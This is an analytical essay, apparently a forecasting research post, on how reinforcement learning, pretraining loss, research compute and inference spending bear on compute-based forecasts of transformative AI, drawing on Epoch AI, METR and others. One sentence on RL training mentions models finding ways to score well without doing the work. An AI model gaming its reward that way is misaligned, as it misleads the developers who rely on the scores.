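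The points on such an index aren't equal units of ability either. In the mathematics index that Epoch AI built for the same analysis, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that going from 137 to 147 takes the same increase in compute as going from 127 to 137, yet the conversion assumes it does when it extends GPT-4.5's 10 points to o3's 22.

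Differences in test settings matter less. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. This could distort comparisons between the two companies, but the conversion uses only OpenAI's models. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its own index, close to Anthropic's scores for them. Using 147.1 instead of 149 for o3 would reduce its gain to 20 points and lower the compute equivalent of that gain from 160 times to 100 times.

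Loss is also a slightly unreliable measure of a base model's quality. Kaplan points out that a developer can raise the loss without weakening the finished product, for instance by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) declines at the end of pretraining. This hardly affects GPT-4o and o1 if they share a base model, but it could make GPT-4.5's loss a less reliable measure of how good its pretraining was.

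### Nineteen open models

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the same effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss (its error in predicting text) on text that appeared after its training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss.

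The formula explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores. If two models have equally good bases, it predicts that the one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period. So about half of their progress (52 per cent, with an interval of 35 to 75) came from something other than a lower loss.

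At the rate at which GPT-4.5 gained points from added pretraining compute, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about five each year if R is 10, or by about two if R is 3. OpenAI's own figures give a similar split. The AECI score rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and this gain is 45 per cent of the total rise.

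Ivanov's half includes longer reasoning, better fine-tuning data and distillation from stronger closed models as well as RL. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models. But the figure is based on 19 models instead of four, and it suggests that o3 wasn't a fluke.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

The losses of OpenAI's models up to late 2025 fit the view that RL lowers the compute requirement very well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2's loss differs little from GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size.

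Pretraining may have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the flat stretch in OpenAI's chart suggests. GPT-4o and later models use a larger vocabulary of tokens than GPT-4, which packs more text into each token and makes each one harder to predict. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The problem would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3.

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as about four to ten. Scores on Epoch's index didn't speed up nearly as much.

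Unless lower loss no longer improves performance, some of the 2026 gains came from better pretraining rather than RL. The new data also cast doubt on the conversion from loss to points. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points for a drop of 0.028 in loss. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year should add 56 points a year from pretraining alone, but OpenAI's models gained about 17 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and Astra in November 2026, even with RL included.

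The same problem appears over the whole period. Astra's loss is 0.761, which is 0.143 below GPT-4o's. If each unit of loss reduction raised the score as much as it did for GPT-4.5, Astra would score 178, and it actually scores 176.4. The fall in loss would then explain OpenAI's entire gain since GPT-4o, including the 22 points that o3 had already gained without a fall in loss.

There are two possible explanations, with opposite implications for the compute requirement. The same drop in loss may add fewer points as models get stronger. Between o3 and Astra, each drop of 0.028 came with a gain of only 5.4 points, even though that gain includes the effect of further RL. If each drop still requires a tenfold increase in compute, matching a 22-point gain through pretraining would take four such increases at this level, so RL would save more compute than the table suggests. Alternatively, the gains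 from pretraining and RL may overlap. A better base model may already do some of what RL taught GPT-4o to do, in which case RL adds less to it and saves less compute as pretraining improves. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing scores for Astra's base model with only light post-training, but it hasn't.

### Explanations for the mismatch

METR suggests that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain why loss broke from its trend while the capability measures didn't. It proposed this in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Benchmark scores depend on this skill, but loss doesn't capture it because loss measures the prediction of one token at a time. From 2024 to 2025, models may have got much better at using long outputs, which would have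 raised their scores without lowering their loss. If that source of improvement slowed just as pretraining sped up, the index would have kept roughly its old pace. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research.

The pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the research it had saved up, and then used compute that it could have used earlier. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

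If gw is right, the steep slope is partly a backlog and won't last, and the flat losses of 2023 to 2025 are a poor measure of what pretraining could have achieved. RL looked so good by comparison partly because OpenAI's pretraining was going badly. Lowering the loss by 0.062, which corresponds to o3's 22 points at GPT-4.5's rate, would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the old slope and would take about five months at the new one.

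Ord worries that the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out text is small. More specifically, Ord objects that the test consists of code, and developers have been putting more code into their training data. A model that has seen more code will predict code better without being better at everything else.

Ivanov measured the loss of his 19 models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his result changed little depending on which one he used. This weakens the worry about code in general, though it can't rule out a quirk in OpenAI's own test set.

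Anthropic's losses are a second check because they come from different code and models. They also fall faster in 2026, but only about 2.4 times as fast, not seven. Between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Anthropic's best internal model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or 0.043 a year. Unreleased models account for almost half of that second fall, since the best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Pretraining therefore seems to have accelerated, but the sevenfold figure appears specific to OpenAI.

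The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist interprets Anthropic's recent progress as the gains from RL arriving late. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment on METR's findings points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, large-scale RL may have been the cause in both cases. But Anthropic's loss also fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between Sonnet 3.7 and Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump written before Anthropic published its losses, cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the company had scaled up or improved pretraining. The losses support his guess that pretraining improved, but they aren't enough to determine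 how much of the jump that improvement caused.

The scores of Anthropic's newer models also don't closely track their losses. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. An internal model from August scored 1.6 points lower than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243).

### Lower loss without more compute

The requirement is a quantity of compute, but none of these losses shows how much compute was used to reach it. Better data and methods can improve a base model just as a larger training run can, but the conversion from loss to compute assumes that a larger run is necessary.

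Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) tested how large those improvements have been. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 44.

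Their models used at least a million times less compute than the leading ones. Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully matters less at large scale, where a model has capacity to spare, and that 3.7 understates the importance of better recipes because they made very large runs possible. The result still shows why a fall in loss isn't evidence of a matching rise in FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and their losses are the lowest the company has released.

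The factor of 160 is therefore the increase in compute needed to get o3's gain with the algorithms of early 2025. A developer who waited for better pretraining methods could have got part of the gain with much less compute. RL methods have also improved since o3, so the estimate of how much compute RL saves will change as either kind of training becomes more efficient.

### Pachocki's case for pretraining

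Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He rejects the idea that RL is a separate source of ability and says the other methods are mostly "harnessing" what is already there. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that benchmark scores rise in a nearly straight line as models get better at compressing text. But the paper was written before o1, when developers differed much less in what they did after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are a clear exception to this pattern.

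Pachocki can accept the exception because he thinks o3 makes better use of the same base model. He would predict that gains from RL will run out unless the base model improves. His best evidence is the loss at which new abilities appeared. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that they began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. Pachocki places the next stage at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

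The models that solved those problems had also received far more RL than o3, so the timing doesn't show which of the two causes was responsible. A test that could separate them would apply as much RL as Astra received to a base model with a loss of 0.90, then check whether it could do the same mathematics. No developer has reported running such a test. Kaplan evidently expects that RL could make up for a good deal of pretraining. He objects to a limit on loss partly because developers would respond by applying very intense RL to smaller and cheaper base models, and this wouldn't worry him if he thought the resulting models would be weak.

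If Pachocki is right, RL lowers the requirement only for abilities that the base model almost has. A forecaster still needs to know how low the loss must go before the base model almost has transformative abilities, and nobody knows that. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki forecasts that models will next change in kind at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he gives no figure for the loss at which AI would transform the economy.

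## The view that reinforcement learning moves forecasts once and by little

OpenAI multiplied its RL compute by ten between o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that developers could keep up this pace only briefly, because they had started from so little RL compute. Vladimir Nesov made a similar argument a few months later. In their account, RL compute grows very fast until it rivals pretraining compute, and from then on it can grow only as fast as total compute. Models would get a one-off boost, and the long-run trend would then resume from a slightly higher level.

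### How soon reinforcement learning catches up

A tenfold increase every four months comes to a thousandfold a year. Training compute as a whole was growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's article for Epoch AI, so RL was gaining on pretraining by a factor of 250 a year. If it started at 1 per cent of pretraining, it had to gain a factor of 100. That takes

log 100 / log 250 ≈ 0.83 years

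or ten months. Over those ten months pretraining compute grows to about 3.2 times its starting level, and RL compute to about 320 times.

A different starting share or growth rate for RL compute changes the result by months rather than years. Josh You allowed for a tenfold increase every three to five months and expected RL to match pretraining compute by 2026. The table gives the number of months until RL uses as many FLOP as pretraining.

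| RL compute at the start, relative to pretraining | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 3% | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Josh You relied on the old estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's chip-hours imply 6 to 24 times less. Starting that much lower delays RL's catch-up with pretraining by four to seven months at the four-month pace. However, developers run short of chips rather than FLOP. If pretraining runs at 25 per cent of a chip's peak and RL at 10 per cent, RL uses as many chip-hours as pretraining once it uses 40 per cent as many FLOP, about two months before the FLOP are equal.

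xAI's chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached equality by July 2025. Epoch AI is less sure, and its notes on the model allow for RL compute anywhere between 10 and 100 per cent of pretraining.

Once RL has caught up, its compute grows fourfold a year instead of a thousandfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude instead of three. If scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute, as they do in OpenAI's charts, each year's added RL compute then improves them only a fifth as much as before.

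Josh You cautioned that developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of compute, which would end the boost early. He also noted that if most of the progress in reasoning models came from better data and algorithms, progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

Nesov applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 50% success. These horizons had begun to grow faster, and Nesov thought RL catching up with pretraining was a plausible cause. If so, and the catch-up ended soon, it would have moved the older trend forward by less than a year.

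### From orders of magnitude to years

To convert a change in the FLOP requirement into a change of date, a forecaster divides it by the growth rate of effective compute, with both in orders of magnitude:

shift in years = log₁₀(new requirement / old requirement) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. At that rate, doubling the FLOP requirement makes the forecast date for transformative AI 0.3 years later. A hundredfold increase makes it 1.9 years later, and a tenfold cut makes it 0.9 years earlier.

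Fourfold annual growth in physical compute fits the largest known training runs. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, an increase of 3.9-fold a year. But training compute for a single developer's main models can grow much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, about three times GPT-4's figure after 29 months, or 1.6-fold a year. Anthropic's growth looks similarly slow. Epoch AI estimates 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶.

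A forecast of available compute depends on how much a developer could put into one training run, which may be far more than it chooses to. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show compute spending growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so three- to fourfold a year still seems a fair estimate of growth in physical compute. It may be a little low, because chips are also getting cheaper.

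The threefold figure for algorithms comes from data up to 2025, and progress may have sped up since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI systems are speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

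If every order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of index points, doubling the pace of index growth means doubling the orders of magnitude added each year. Twelvefold annual growth in effective compute then becomes 144-fold. That assumption is shaky, so the last column is an extreme case. The other columns combine threefold algorithmic progress with 1.6-fold, threefold and fourfold growth in physical compute.

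| Change in the requirement | 4.8-fold growth | 9-fold growth | 12-fold growth | 144-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +0.4 years | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Rises tenfold | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Rises 100-fold | +2.9 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Rises 10,000-fold | +5.9 | +4.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| Falls tenfold | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Falls 160-fold | −3.2 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

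The 10,000-fold rise follows from Ord's figures if RL has to replace a hundredfold increase in pretraining. The 160-fold cut comes from the larger estimate of how much more pretraining compute o3's gains would have required without RL. Cotra's distribution for the requirement spans some twenty orders of magnitude, or over 18 years of growth at twelvefold a year. Even a hundredfold error about RL is fairly small by comparison.

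However, this growth rate probably won't last. Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that developers can't keep raising their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until around 2050.

A change in the requirement moves the date further if growth in effective compute slows. Suppose developers are five orders of magnitude short of the requirement at the end of 2026, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year for three years, then 4.8-fold a year. They would close the gap in mid-2032. If RL raised the requirement a hundredfold, they would need until 2035, a delay of 2.9 years, compared with 1.9 years if twelvefold growth had continued. The delay could be longer still if slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, since researchers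 need compute for experiments. RL therefore has little effect on the date mainly in forecasts where transformative AI arrives before spending levels off.

### When progress sped up

If RL gave models a one-off boost, progress should have sped up when developers began scaling RL and slowed again after it caught up.

At first sight, the speed-up in AI progress came too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its capability index up to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, when the pace rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for that date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely known reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, after the interval ended.

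But the method may have put the bend too early, because it allowed no sudden jump. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data. On the three measures where progress sped up, the best choice overall was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

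Epoch AI updated these lines in September 2026. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the other line, and it rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, the two meet around February 2024. A fit that allows the slope to change but not the level to jump would tend to date the change several months too early, so the April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

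However, reasoning was not the only source of improvement. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score rose by only 0.3 points. Over the next year, up to GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning models gained 11 points. Part of what looks like an RL boost may therefore be a recovery from an unusually slow year.

METR's time horizons show something similar. Epoch AI dates a 40 per cent acceleration in them to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. But in its copy of METR's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, already had a horizon of about 19 minutes, more than double the best figure from 2023. The first reasoning model in the data, o1-preview, reached 22 minutes, and an October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes.

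Neither measure can isolate the effect of RL in any case, because the date of a bend in the trend can't separate changes that happened together. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more RL, spending more on inference and having models write out their reasoning within the same few months.

### Whether progress has slowed again

The step from o1 to o3 gives a rough idea of how large the slowdown should have been. o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 4.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, three tenfold increases a year would add about 13 points, whereas fourfold annual growth would add fewer than 3. If everything else continued at the older pace of 6 points a year, total progress would fall to about 9 points a year. This assumes that extra RL compute produced all of o3's gain, which probably overstates RL's effect.

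Epoch AI's scores show no such fall. The table uses GPT-5's release in August 2025 as the dividing line for the leading models and for OpenAI. For Anthropic, which reached the frontier later, it uses the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Developer | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from any developer | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.8 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 |
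| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.8 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 23.2 |

A one-off boost from RL might not be visible in the leading score if companies got it at different times, so that one sped up as another slowed. That might explain Anthropic's late acceleration, but OpenAI started scaling RL first and hadn't slowed by April 2026. Perhaps RL hadn't caught up with pretraining as early as xAI's chart suggested. Or OpenAI's renewed gains from pretraining may have made up for slower gains from RL, in which case Josh You and Nesov could be right about RL but wrong about the overall pace of progress.

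Progress then moved above the trend. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to the leading models up to June, implies about 167.9 for that date, with a 90 per cent interval for the next leading model of 164.4 to 173.9. The score is about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and at the edge of the interval. One model at the edge would be fairly weak evidence of faster progress, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same a week later.

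A score of 174 is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in 2026. But Fable 5.2 also has a better base model than its predecessors, so the score doesn't show that RL is still producing large gains. It also doesn't show how useful the model is. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

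METR's time horizons should be a better test, since they mostly measure the kinds of task that RL trains most directly. Results up to August 2025 gave the view some support. Ryan Greenblatt had thought a large RL scale-up might bring horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps.

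The horizons then grew faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Cotra's January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

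These figures allow a rough check of Nesov's estimate. If GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes had doubled every 210 days, it would have reached about 2.9 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is about 14 months ahead of that trend, with a range of six months to two and a half years from the uncertainty in its horizon alone. A boost of less than a year is still possible, but the central estimate is already more than a year.

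The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons, though it also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in these human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A plausible error in the human times could, however, raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

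If RL caught up in late 2025 or early 2026, a return to the old doubling time should have been visible during 2026, but METR's measure became unreliable around then. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, and it had published no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The best models fail so few of its tasks that a slowdown and a further acceleration would look much the same.

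*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on a model-training exercise and on information from Anthropic. Neither result fits an RL boost that ended in 2025, unless another source of progress has replaced it.

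In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI systems doing research. nostalgebraist attributes it to Anthropic scaling up RL later than OpenAI did. Anthropic's scores fit both explanations, but the two imply different forecasts. If Anthropic is getting a late boost from RL, its pace should drop back once RL catches up with its pretraining, probably within about a year. If AI systems are speeding up the research, effective compute will keep growing faster, and a given change in the FLOP requirement will move the forecast date by less each year.

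## The view that training compute is no longer the right quantity to forecast

A FLOP requirement links what AI can do to the compute used in one training run, and Anthropic's recent progress fits this poorly. METR researchers found that the pace of that progress had roughly doubled, and they are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They are less sure how large the speed-up is. Their estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other developers' models.

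Developers also use compute for research before the final training run, and the finished model uses more each time someone gives it a task. If these uses now account for much of AI progress, a forecast based on the size of one training run could be wrong even if its estimate of the FLOP requirement were perfect.

### Research before the final run

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on R&D compute went to final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of released models.

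| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D spending as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

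Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs themselves. They converted each model's estimated FLOP into dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Developers pay for compute before a model comes out, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and chip utilisation rates.

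The MiniMax figure is the least certain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training compute and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2 per cent (90 per cent interval 6.4 to 23.5). That is probably too low, because MiniMax's R&D total still includes any spending on Hailuo research.

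All these shares are in dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If OpenAI's experiments used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs' 9.6 per cent of the spending would account for about 17.5 per cent of the FLOP.

RL could widen the gap between the compute used for research and the compute used for final runs. A pretraining team can test an idea on small models and use a scaling law to guess how it will work on a large one. An RL team also has to choose the tasks, their difficulty, the scoring rule and the maximum length of a rollout, and check that the model hasn't found a way to score well without doing the work. Small models are less useful for testing these choices, because a model that fails every hard task gets no signal from any of them. If a team tries 20 sets of tasks with three scoring rules each, and every trial takes 5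 per cent of the compute of the final RL run, the 60 trials take three times as much compute as the final run.

The gap could also narrow, because all 60 trials can start from the same pretrained model and because RL uses chips so inefficiently that it makes the final run more expensive. The three estimates can't show whether the gap widens or narrows overall. The OpenAI estimate covers 2024, when RL runs were still tiny, and there is no later figure for the company.

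Research compute can speed up progress even if training runs stay the same size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling R&D compute alone makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast, and doubling labour, whether human or AI, makes it about 1.46 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up by less, because some of it comes from larger training runs. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that twice the expected experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

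METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because a company has good reason to give more compute to researchers who have become more productive. That is a sensible guess about how Anthropic behaves, but the company hasn't published how fast its experiment compute has grown.

### Spending on each task

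A model's measured ability also depends on how much compute it is allowed to use per task. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the compute budget. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so the gap between old and new models widens as the budget grows.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows a better algorithm as a leftward shift in the curve of ability against training compute. If new models improve most at high spending per task, the shift is larger for a $1,000 task budget than for a $1 budget. Effective compute is then harder to calculate, because there is no single efficiency gain to multiply training compute by.

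In a July note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) concludes that a score at one fixed budget is unsatisfactory if performance would keep rising with a larger budget. It suggests also reporting how fast performance rises with spending. If the relationship is a power law, a single number, the elasticity, is enough to describe this. For example, an elasticity of 0.5 means that quadrupling spending doubles the score.

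Within limits, a developer can use more inference compute to make up for less training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. At that rate, if a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP can do a job for $1 of inference, one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would need about $25, and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP about $630. The estimate is close to the rate Ord used to compare RL with pretraining.

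The FLOP requirement therefore depends on what people will pay per task. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a user willing to pay $25 per task instead of $1 gets the same ability almost a year sooner. A forecast that doesn't specify a budget per task is ambiguous by at least that much.

Inference compute can replace training compute only over a limited range, so a developer can't make up for a very small training run by running inference for a year. MIRI found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period it examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any token budget. Larger models also gained more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, the tasks that matter most for transformative AI.

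A model's cost per task can rise because the tasks are larger, even if the model needs no more compute for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this case from inference scaling by comparing the model's cost with a person's. If a person charges $100 an hour, a model that uses $5 of compute on a one-hour task and $200 on a 40-hour task costs 5 per cent as much as the person on both. If the longer task instead takes $2,000 of compute, the model costs 50 per cent as much, and further increases would soon make it too expensive to use. Training compute has less of this problem because a developer can spread its cost over every user.

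### Working longer than in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve with more compute per task only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the latter behavior compute extrapolation. The distinction affects how much RL compute a forecast needs.

If a model trained on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens can't extrapolate to longer ones, letting it write a million tokens won't help. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had this limitation. The paper *e3* likewise found that most reasoning models of the time stopped improving beyond the token budget used in training. Its remedy was to train models to explore by chaining steps such as generating, checking and refining an answer, and testing several hypotheses before choosing one.

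To keep one unusually long training task from distorting the comparison, Tillman sets the limit, N, at the compute per task below which 99 per cent of training compute was used. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those the earlier trend would have given:

performance at compute x = f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N))

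Here f is the curve fitted to performance below N. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 60 at N. At 100 times N, it would score 80 if the old trend continued, 70 with a slope of 0.5, and 60 with a slope of zero.

Long tasks could need considerably less RL compute if models can extrapolate to tasks longer than those they trained on. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a job that needs a million tokens per attempt, a model that can't extrapolate has to train on rollouts of that length, and 10 million of them take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model can work well at ten times its training length, it can train on rollouts of 100,000 tokens instead, and 10 million of those take 8 × 10²³ FLOP. This assumes that shorter rollouts teach the same skills, which is far from certain for something like running a project. Where the assumption holds,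 it weakens the argument that longer tasks must require ever more RL compute.

Tillman believes developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some areas. High ceilings are probably easier to reach in mathematics or cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress, than in work where improvement is hard to recognise. Outsiders can't measure either number properly, because developers don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

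### Forecasting from observed trends

The AI Futures Project argued in December 2025 that benchmark trends had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its AI Futures Model still has a threshold in effective compute, but unlike Cotra, the forecasters infer it from trends in what AI can do.

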